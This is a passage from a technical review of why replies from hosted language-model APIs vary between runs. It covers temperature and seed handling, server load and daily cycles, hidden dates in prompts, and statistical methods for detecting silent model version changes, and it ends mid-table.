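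The 20-point difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives p ≈ 0.14, and an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +44 points. The interval assumes that the 50 replies with a fixed seed were independent. If the seed partly worked, as it did in trendig's test, some of those replies were near-copies, and the evidence for a difference is even weaker.

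The variation among the 50 replays is the more important result. The first three replies contained three different programs. Only a serving factor could cause this if the seed worked, but ordinary sampling noise would produce the same variation if the provider ignored the seed. Comparing success rates can't show which was the cause.

A separate experiment in the same paper gave a result that is hard to reconcile with these. On the blocks task with 50 different seeds, 44 of 50 programs (88%) were exactly right, compared with 56% in the replay test with varying seeds. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large (p < 0.01). The runs in the separate experiment averaged 1.6 model calls each, so retries after a failure may account for some of the gap. It is safest to treat the success rate of about a third as specific to one request on one occasion.

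### From T=0 to ordinary temperatures

Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of programs for CodeContests disagreed on 41% of test outputs at T=0 and on 73% at T=1. This doesn't mean that serving factors cause more than half of the variation an ordinary user sees, because a shift that flips a near-tie at T=0 hardly matters at T=1, where the random draw would make most of the programs differ anyway.

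The same study includes a more direct test. OpenAI's API can return several completions for one request, so the researchers compared five programs from a single request with five from separate requests. The table shows the average share of test outputs that matched between two programs.

| | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five programs from one request | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Five separate requests | 0.59 | 0.27 |

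At T=0, programs behaved differently only when they came from separate requests. The cause of the variation therefore changed between requests, as the batch, machine or cache contents might. The server may have computed one program and copied it five times, which would explain the agreement within a request but not the differences between requests. At T=1, programs from the same request agreed no more often than programs from separate requests, which suggests that serving factors added little to the variation at that temperature.

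This is probably the best evidence from a commercial API that serving factors matter little at ordinary temperatures, but it is coarse. The paper's percentages imply that the single-request tests covered only 83 to 92 of the 165 problems. Measuring agreement on test outputs could also miss a contribution of a few per cent from serving factors, and the model is old.

Variation at T=0 is evidence of a serving factor only if the endpoint applies the temperature setting. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a cloud endpoint for Gemini 3 Pro that did not. At T=0.7, more than 99% of runs gave identical sequences of actions. When the researchers also set top-p to 0.95, they saw an average of 3.2 different sequences per question.

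An ignored temperature setting would be a worse fault in a test at T=0, because sampling noise would then be mistaken for the effect of a serving factor. The same paper lists GPT-5 at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, with averages of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 different action sequences in five runs. But *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. The averages barely change, as one would expect if the setting had no effect. In that case, the GPT-5 runs labelled T=0 include ordinary sampling noise.

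### How far scores move between runs

The other three models in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* show that actions can vary while accuracy stays steady. Each model attempted the same 20 questions five times at each temperature.

| Model | Different action sequences, T = 0 | Different action sequences, T = 0.7 | Accuracy, T = 0 | Accuracy, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 85% | 85% |
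| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 | 75% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 | 82% | 82% |

With 20 questions, a difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Comparing sequences of actions is also coarser than comparing text, so the two models that scored 1.0 at T=0 may still have worded their reasoning differently each time.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a much larger test of agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests decide whether a repair works. The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and feed the results back to it. Each pair attempted all 500 problems ten times at T=0 and ten times at the temperature the model's makers recommend, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

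Of the three models, only Devstral-2 ran on a commercial API, provided by its maker, Mistral. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own GPUs with vLLM. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and host | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, Mistral's API | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 (T = 0.2) | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
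| Devstral-2, Mistral's API | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 (T = 0.2) | 35.4% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, own servers | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 (T = 0.6) | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, own servers | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 (T = 0.6) | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, own servers | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 (T = 1) | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, own servers | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 (T = 1) | 19.2% ± 1.5 |

The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs, and in four of them it was larger. Ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, however, so the increases may be due to chance. The hosted model was not obviously less stable than the local ones.

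T=0 helps so little because an agent's runs are long and the first difference comes early. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at T=1 and at token 56 at T=0, out of many thousands. In one pair of T=0 runs, Qwen3-32B wrote 93 identical tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework. It then wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code in one run and "check" the source in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the problem. The runs diverged before either had called a tool, so the tools cannot have caused the divergence.

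Once two runs have diverged, they differ about as much as two sampled runs would. This is another reason not to subtract the variation at T=0 from the variation at a higher temperature. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the subtraction would give a negative value for sampling noise (1.1² − 1.6²).

The spread also looks like the sum of many separate accidents. If the 500 tasks in a run succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of the score cannot exceed

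$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}$$

where p is the average success rate. For a rate of 64% this is about 2.1 points, and all 12 measured values lie below their limits. A serving state that lasted through a whole run and made the agent better or worse at everything could have pushed the spread above the limit. None did, although the limit is loose enough to hide a small effect of that kind.

Comparing agents requires repeated runs, whatever causes the results to vary. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a true difference of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36.

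### Models released in 2026

Repeat tests at T=0 are getting harder because newer models often do not accept a temperature setting. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), for instance, could set T=0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but had to leave GPT-5-mini at its default. Most tests of the latest models therefore use the provider's default settings, so the variation in replies combines sampling noise with the effects of any serving factors.

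In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) made 1,200 calls to six models within about three minutes on September 1, 2026. Each model received four wordings of a request for six numbers from 1 to 49, 50 times each, with every call in a new conversation. The table covers the prompt "Give me six different random numbers between 1 and 49", with an instruction to reply with the numbers only. Żatuchin counted replies with the same six numbers as identical, regardless of order.

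| Model | Valid replies | Distinct replies | Share of the most common reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 50 | 3 | 96% |
| sonar (Perplexity) | 50 | 9 | 80% |
| mistral-large | 45 | 6 | 64% |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 50 | 14 | 62% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 50 | 13 | 36% |
| grok-4.5 | 50 | 36 | 8% |

When asked for an exercise plan at temperature 0, GPT-4.1 returned a different text every time, while gpt-5.6-luna gave the same six numbers 48 times out of 50 at its default settings. For grok-4.5, the share of the most common reply rose from 8% to 72% when the prompt was changed to "Pick six lottery numbers between 1 and 49". The number of different replies thus depends so heavily on the length of the reply and the wording of the request that it is weak evidence about the server.

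Response caching by the provider may also have made these replies more alike, and Żatuchin did not rule it out. Unlike a prefix cache, a response cache stores a complete reply and returns it when the same request arrives again. If a provider used one, the 50 calls would contain fewer than 50 draws from the model, and a researcher would underestimate the sampling noise.

The largest recent collection, *Ask Again* (2026), covers consumer products rather than APIs. It reports about 20,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, in 1,200 sets of repeated questions. Within a set, at most 0.062% of pairs had the same text. The lists of recommendations varied much less, at least for ChatGPT. On a measure of overlap between ranked lists, where 1 means identical, pairs of ChatGPT answers with the same model label scored 0.953 and pairs of Gemini answers scored 0.685. Nearly all the ChatGPT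 answers carried the label gpt-5-5, but users of these products cannot fix the sampling settings or the instructions that the company adds.

*Ask Again* also tests whether answers become less similar over time. Within a set, the correlation between the similarity of two answers and the time between them was −0.002 for ChatGPT, 0.008 for Gemini and 0.009 for Perplexity, each from about 480,000 pairs. But the typical set took only three to seven minutes to collect, so a change that builds up over hours would not appear in these correlations.

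## Time of day and server load in hosted models

Some users report that commercial models give worse replies at busy times of the day or week. Heavy traffic could affect replies in two ways, which require different tests.

More traffic means larger batches, which change how the model's calculations are rounded. These rounding differences can change which of several nearly tied tokens ranks first, so even at temperature 0 the wording of a reply may depend on the time of day. In Xin and colleagues' tests, however, accuracy did not measurably depend on load, and at ordinary temperatures sampling noise is much larger than this effect.

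A provider could also save computing power at peak times. Tschisgale and Wulff list several methods, including shortening the prompt, sending requests to a quantized model and choosing tokens from a reduced vocabulary. These methods could lower average quality at any temperature. If one call in ten went to a model that scored 30 points lower, the average score would fall by three points during that time. A customer could detect the drop only by averaging over many replies.

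### When requests arrive

*BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10.31 million requests to OpenAI's models, logged over 213 days at one regional organisation that has more than 3,000 users and buys access through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Use of the chat service peaked in working hours on weekdays and fell at night and at weekends. API requests, which outnumbered chat requests by about 20 to one, followed no such cycle. They came in dense, irregular bursts that the researchers think may be automated.

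A provider's total traffic may not show this irregularity. The organisation's API requests to ChatGPT averaged only about one every five seconds, so a single automated job could make up most of an afternoon's traffic. Across thousands of organisations, such bursts would partly cancel out, and a shared daily pattern could appear.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found a daily pattern in API traffic on AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes requests to many providers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). From October to December 2025, traffic was lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. Beijing time and highest between 3 and 4 p.m., with a second plateau in the evening. Weekdays had sharper peaks than weekends. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that providers differ,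 but this has little bearing on when requests arrive.

About 89% of AI Ping's requests came from within China, and its traffic peaks in the middle of the night in New York. A service's busy hours thus depend on where its customers live. Neither study measured whether answers got worse when traffic was heavy.

### One physics question every three hours

Tschisgale and Wulff looked for such an effect directly. The current version of their paper, *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026), reports daily and weekly cycles. They sent the same question to a fixed snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, with the temperature set to 1. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, is about how long two batteries can power two bulbs in different circuits. Only one of its four options is correct. The model earned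 0.25 points for each option it correctly selected or left out, so a reply could score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

The 6,930 replies had a mean score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260. Scores did not drift significantly over the three months (p = 0.303). They were generally higher between 06:00 and 18:00 German time and lower between 21:00 and 03:00. Of the 56 combinations of weekday and hour, Wednesday at 09:00 had the highest average and Tuesday at 03:00 the lowest.

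Those extremes are weaker evidence than they seem. Each combination's average covers about 125 replies, so its standard error is about 0.023. Even if the model's true accuracy never changed, the best and worst of 56 such averages would typically differ by about 0.11.

To look for regular cycles, Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores at each time point and applied Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies and measures how much each contributes to the variation. Six frequencies passed their significance test. By their calculation, these six explained 20.3% of the variance in the averages and together produced swings of up to 0.139 points.

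The researchers suggest that server load may explain the variation by hour. The best hour, 09:00 in Germany, falls at night across North America, where OpenAI has many users. They call this reasoning speculative and note that an old model snapshot probably runs on its own machines, so it may not share the load of OpenAI's other models.

### How much variation ten random replies would produce

The ten-reply averages would vary even if nothing at OpenAI changed. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the remaining 80% of the variance to sampling noise, but they do not check whether ten random replies would produce that much noise, although their published figures are enough to do so.

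If every reply came from the same distribution, the averages would have a variance of

$$\frac{0.260^2}{10} = 0.00676$$

The observed averages had a standard deviation of 0.0829, or a variance of 0.00687. Sampling noise can account for nearly all of this variance. The remaining 0.00011, less than 2% of the total, includes the effects of everything that changed between time points, including the time of day.

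The same arithmetic works in reverse. The six waves have a combined power of 0.001392. If they were real, that amount would add to the sampling noise, and the averages should have had a variance of

$$0.001392 + \frac{0.260^2 - 0.001392}{10} \approx 0.0080$$

The observed variance is 14% lower than this. With 693 averages, chance would typically shift the variance by only about 5%.

The estimate of less than 2% is uncertain. Technical problems left nine time points without data, and the researchers filled them with the overall mean. If the published standard deviation includes those points, the true variance is about 1% higher, and the share that changes over time could explain rises to about 3%. After also allowing for chance, that share could be as high as roughly an eighth, which would mean that the model's true average score varied over time with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The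 data give no good reason to think that performance changed, though they do not show that it was constant.

### Six peaks among 88 frequencies

The significance test helps explain how six peaks could appear in data that are almost entirely noise. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the time points 1,000 times, which destroys any cycle, and recorded the power at each frequency each time. They counted a frequency as significant if its power in the real data exceeded 95% of the shuffled values for that frequency. The analysis covers 88 frequencies, so four or five should pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass in about 28% of series that contained no cycle.

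The method spreads each wave over several neighbouring frequencies, so those frequencies are not independent. The expected number of false peaks stays the same, but they come in clusters, so a count of six is not unusual. The peaks at 7.3 and 5.5 days are next to each other in the analysis and may be one fluctuation counted twice.

Peaks caused by chance would also produce a figure close to 20.3%. With the paper's settings, pure noise of this variance has an average power of about 0.00012 at each frequency, and the 95% threshold should lie near 0.00021. Six false peaks above that threshold would have a combined power of at least 0.00126, or 18% of the variance by the paper's formula. The swing of 0.139 points comes from adding up the same six waves, so it is no more reliable.

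The peaks might still support the theory if they fell at the periods it predicts. The table compares each peak with the closest period that a daily rhythm varying over the week would produce.

| Observed period | Power | Closest predicted period |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | 7 days |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | 7 days |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | 28.0 hours |
| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | 21.0 hours |
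| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | 8.4 hours |
| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | 8.4 hours |

No peak appears at 24 hours, although one of the 88 frequencies has a period of 23.9 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily rhythm whose strength changes over the week can show up on either side of 24 hours instead. With t in days and m for the strength of the weekly change, the simplest case is

$$\left(1+m\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{7}\right)\cos 2\pi t = \cos 2\pi t + \tfrac{m}{2}\cos\tfrac{12\pi t}{7} + \tfrac{m}{2}\cos\tfrac{16\pi t}{7}$$

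The last two waves, called sidebands, have periods of 28 and 21 hours. When m is 1, the daily rhythm vanishes completely at one point in the week, yet each sideband is only half as large as the 24-hour wave. The sidebands become larger than the 24-hour wave only if m exceeds 2. The daily pattern then reverses for part of the week, so the best hours become the worst, which quieter weekends alone would not cause.

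Two peaks also fit poorly. The researchers suggest that the 30.9-hour peak is the 28-hour sideband, displaced by limited frequency resolution. But the analysis included periods of 29.2 and 27.6 hours, both closer to 28, and neither was significant. The researchers explain the 9.6-hour peak as a sideband of a 12-hour wave and give the expected periods as 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but their formula, 2 ± 1/7 cycles per day, gives 12.9 and 11.2 hours.

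Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task, that ten replies per time point leave a lot of noise, and that their data cannot establish a cause. They propose a comparison with a local model as a next step, because a model without shared traffic should show weaker cycles or none. Their data and code are public, so other researchers can settle part of the question without new requests. They could run the full analysis on each of the 1,000 shuffled series and count the peaks to see how often chance produces six. No direct reply or replication appears to have come out by early December 2026.

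### Other comparisons by hour and weekday

A much larger set of calls shows almost no link between accuracy and the time of the call. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They could compare correctness with the time of the call for 50,173 calls, about half of the total. After they controlled for the question and for whether the call went through the API or the chat product, the hour of day explained at most 0.11% of the variance for any of the seven versions, and the weekday at most 0.04%.

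Even these figures probably overstate the effect. An hourly model fits 23 extra terms, which can explain a tenth of a per cent of the variance by chance when there are about 7,000 calls per system. If the 0.11% were real, the accuracy of a system that averages 90% would vary from hour to hour with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The cycles that Tschisgale and Wulff report would be about 2% of the variance of single replies, nearly 20 times the 0.11% figure.

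The comparison is not a replication, since the models and questions differ. Many of the questions were easy for these models, which makes a decline harder to detect. Most systems answered each set of questions within a few days, so the weekday result is based on few repetitions of each day. The statistical model estimates an hourly effect shared by all questions, so it could detect a general loss of quality but would miss changes in the order of near-ties, which help on some questions and hurt on others.

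In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on five days in 2025, including a weekend. Their agents searched simulated particle collisions for signs of a hidden new particle by writing and running their own analysis code. Response times were shorter at the weekend, which the researchers attributed to lighter server load, but the average results stayed roughly the same.

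If heavy load greatly reduced quality, weekday results should have been worse. But the test could easily have missed a modest effect. With 16 runs of each configuration, a few unusually good ones had a large influence. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.4 on the primary measure of success, and its best results were around 10. The daily averages also exclude failed runs, of which there were five on the Monday and four on the Wednesday. Diefenbacher and colleagues consider this normal given the failure rates in their other tests.

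### The date as a rival explanation

Replies can change from day to day regardless of server load, because providers may add the current date to the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found in *Dating the Model* that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had access to the date even when their own prompt did not mention it. They ran three multiple-choice tests on it every day from December 3 to 9, 2025, at temperature 0 with reasoning switched off. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, but scores on one test varied by up to 4% between days.

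Because the scores were identical within each day, rapid changes of batch are unlikely to explain the differences between days. A change at OpenAI that lasted a day or more still could. The customer cannot set the date that OpenAI adds, so this test cannot separate the effect of the date from the effect of a change in the servers.

Open models allow a cleaner comparison. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six open models on their own machines with greedy decoding. Moving the date in the prompt by one day, with nothing else changed, switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched 4.2%. Most of these switches cancelled out. Between two randomly chosen dates from 2024 to 2026, the median change in overall accuracy was 2.3 percentage points.

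Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that no date was good or bad for models in general. Across nine open models, a date moved the scores of two models in the same direction only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. A hidden date could therefore make a model look better on Tuesday than on Monday, but it would not produce a regular weekly cycle unless the text also named the weekday. Within a day, it could explain only a jump when the date changed. A study that compares a single weekday with a single weekend cannot separate the effect of the date from the effect of server load.

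### What response times reveal about load

Customers cannot see how busy a provider's servers are, so they often use response time as a stand-in. Li and colleagues explain that total response time depends on the length of the prompt, waiting in a queue, batching and network delay, as well as the length of the reply. They therefore measure the time to the first token separately from the number of tokens per second after it. With identical prompts, a longer wait for the first token suggests a queue, and slower generation afterwards is consistent with larger batches.

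Other factors also affect both measures. Patodiya's speed test showed that a reply can arrive late simply because its prompt was not in the prefix cache. Providers also improve their systems over time. For several models, Li and colleagues found a shorter wait for the first token at the end of their study than in the first week after the model was listed. Over several months, such improvements could create a false link between speed and quality if the provider also changed the model or its settings.

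Response times depend on traffic relative to capacity, not on traffic alone. In Li and colleagues' study, some providers handled more than a million calls with fewer than 0.3% slow responses, while others with less traffic had nearly 5%. A provider that adds machines at busy hours may show no slowdown, but the added machines could have different GPUs, which can change individual replies.

Very heavy load can also cause requests to fail, so a study that drops failed calls loses data from some of the busiest moments. In the *BurstGPT* records, more than 5% of requests to the ChatGPT chat service failed on average. When Wang, Chen and colleagues replayed similar traffic on their own server, bursts exhausted the memory for stored keys and values, and failures rose sharply. Recording failures and retries along with response times would keep these moments in the data.

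Cost-saving measures are the hardest to detect from response times because their purpose is to keep responses fast. If a provider switched to a quantized model at peak times, replies might arrive as fast as they do at night, or faster. A researcher who used slow replies as the sign of heavy load would then attribute some of the worst replies to quiet periods. Recording the log probabilities of a fixed prompt around the clock would be a more direct check, since a change of model should alter them whether or not it alters the speed.

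## Version changes behind an unchanged model name

A provider can replace or modify a model without changing the name customers use in their requests. Unlike a batch, a new version usually stays in place for weeks or months, so thousands of replies come from the same version. Customers also know when each reply arrived, so if they suspect a change, they can send the same prompts on two dates and test whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution.

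Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of deepseek-chat, a name that DeepSeek has offered since May 2024 and used for several versions of its model. Changes behind the names of dated snapshots and open-weight models are more surprising, because customers expect each of those names to refer to one fixed set of weights.

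### Repeating a benchmark

The most expensive way to detect a version change is to give the endpoint the same test twice. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. These changes were much larger than the variation between repeats. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), repeated runs of the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time in the study's own checks.

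Later papers often cite this study as evidence that models change behind a fixed name. Chauvin and colleagues object that the two versions it compared were explicitly different. The study shows how much a customer's results can change when a provider points a name to a newer version, but not that OpenAI altered a version it had promised to keep fixed.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found that the behaviour of a dated snapshot had changed. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was asked whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each round used 5,400 calls at a temperature of 0.7, and the prompts were byte-for-byte identical across rounds. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the advantage was about four fifths as large in the second year, and the overall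 pattern of biases differed significantly. With only two test dates, the study cannot show when the change happened or whether it came in one step. Facchini also had no stored record from 2025 of the model name that OpenAI returned with each reply, and had to rely on the code that sent the requests to identify the model.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a change behind a Claude 4.6 model name that Anthropic documents as fixed. A single average score could have missed its effects. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary cases. In June the model reasoned before 59% of its replies, but in the configuration the researchers later recovered, it reasoned before all of them.

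Benchmarks are also too expensive to repeat often. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A short benchmark is cheaper but less precise. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score must change by about 11 points between two runs to reach twice the standard error of the difference.

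### Comparing samples of text

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare the text of replies without grading their correctness. They collect replies to the same prompts, at the same settings, from the endpoint under test and from a reference, such as the published weights of an open model. To check for change over time, a customer can use the endpoint's own earlier replies as the reference.

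Because long replies hardly ever match exactly at T=1, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token. Write k(y, y′) for that count, P for the reference and Q for the endpoint. For a single prompt, and leaving out a scaling factor, the distance between the two distributions is

$$D = E[k(y_P, y'_P)] + E[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,E[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two endpoint replies at 14, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply at 11. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sources had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and D would be zero.

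Random sampling makes the measured distance differ from zero even when nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone would produce. The tester pools the replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes D again. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of splits that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

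In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine providers, all offering one of four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Eleven did:

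| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies also seemed less varied than those from the original weights. The researchers had requested T=1, but a lower temperature or a top-p limit could have caused this without any change to the weights. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which passed every test, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

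*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for continuous monitoring. Every few hours, the system sends 800 requests with very short replies, converts the replies into vectors that represent their content, and compares them with an earlier set. The researchers tested the system on their own server by changing one thing at a time. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a change of temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

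They then monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model, at several providers. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker, showed no changes, while nearly every check at DeepInfra triggered an alarm. If the state of DeepInfra's servers had been independent for each request, all the checks would have sampled the same averaged distribution and few would have differed. The alarms therefore suggest that server states lasted through much of each set of 800 requests, although the data cannot identify those states.

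*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* describes a cheaper text test in which the auditor repeatedly asks an endpoint to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. One audit uses 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, but it requires a trusted endpoint for comparison.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reduces the cost further by using only the first token of each reply to carefully chosen prompts. The method depends on how temperature affects two tokens with equal or nearly equal probabilities.

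Suppose an update changes the gap between the top two logits by a small amount δ. This moves the leading token's probability p by about p(1−p)δ/T, and a single draw has a variance of p(1−p). Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives a signal-to-noise ratio for each draw:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = p(1-p)\,\frac{\delta^2}{T^2}$$

If the two tokens tie, p is 1/2 at every temperature, so the ratio is δ²/(4T²) and grows without limit as T approaches 0. If one token leads by a gap d, p(1−p) is roughly e<sup>−d/T</sup> at low temperatures. That factor shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. The paper proves the same result for a full vocabulary and any number of tied tokens, provided the update doesn't move all the tied logits equally, which would leave the tie in place.

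The table shows how many replies a tester would need both before and after an update that changes the gap by 0.01 for the difference to be twice its standard error.

| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320,000 | 340,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,200 | about 120,000 |
| 0.01 | 33 | more than 10<sup>22</sup> |

At a temperature of 1, the tied prompt is hardly better than the other prompt for detecting a version change. At 0.01, a few dozen replies to the tied prompt are enough to detect one, while the other prompt is useless.

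With unlimited precision, two logits would almost never be equal, but rounding makes ties common. To find prompts that produce tied top logits, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at T=0 and keep those that produce more than one first token. If a prompt gives two tokens equally often, three requests return both 75% of the time.

If the software broke ties by a fixed rule and the logits never changed, a tied prompt would always give the same token at T=0. On such software, the search can find these prompts only because batching and other fast-changing serving factors keep shifting the logits slightly. The method therefore uses short-lived variation to find the prompts most sensitive to lasting changes.

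In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin found that the number of requests needed to find a tied prompt approached a limit as the temperature fell, but differed from that limit at exactly T=0. The tie-breaking rule might explain part of the difference, since it applies at T=0 but not at T=0.0001. Chauvin suspects that providers treat T=0 specially, but did not expect such a jump and calls it a mystery.

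Tied prompts are easy to find. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one among the first 1,000 prompts. A prompt tied at one provider was more likely to be tied at another provider of the same model, but not on other models, so the search has to be repeated for each model.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days. They first collected 50 replies to each of up to five tied prompts, then three more every day. They measured change as the total variation between the original and daily replies, and counted a change as lasting only if the average variation stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

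Eight endpoints met this rule. In one case, a public changelog confirmed the cause. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected DeepSeek-V3-0324. Together AI had announced a redirect of that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, so these two hosts may have made a similar switch, but neither change has been matched to a statement from its host.

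The rule probably misses some changes. If a prompt used to give two tokens equally often and now gives only one of them, its total variation is 0.5, exactly the threshold. The rule also could not detect a change in the first or last four days.

### Log probabilities of a single token

Where an API returns log probabilities, tracking them is cheaper still. Chauvin and colleagues request one token of output for the prompt "x" and compare averages, because single readings fluctuate. They take N responses from each of two periods and list every token that appears among the top candidates in any of them. If a response does not list a token, they use the lowest log probability in that response. With ā<sub>i</sub> for the average log probability of token i in each period and n for the number of tokens, the statistic is

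$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.70, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.75, −1.10 and −3.30 in the second. The differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, so S is 0.15. A permutation test works as it does for text, with S in place of D.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They fine-tuned some (trained them further on new examples), removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. Log probabilities reliably revealed the change when one weight in 1,024 was removed. The benchmark of 100 algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. Even one step of fine-tuning on a single example was often detectable, although LoRA fine-tuning, which makes much smaller changes, was harder to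 detect.

The table compares the methods at GPT-4.1 prices. The last column is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure for near-tied prompts comes from the later paper, which used nine models and a wider range of alterations, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Method | What the tester compares | Cost per year of hourly sampling | Chance of ranking a changed model higher |
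|---|---|---|---|
| Short benchmark | Answers to 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |
| Near-tied prompts | First tokens from 5 prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The costs in the first, second and fourth rows correspond to one reply per prompt per hour. At that rate, comparing ten replies from before a change with ten from after it would take 20 hours of data.

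### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Because the method is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Total years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
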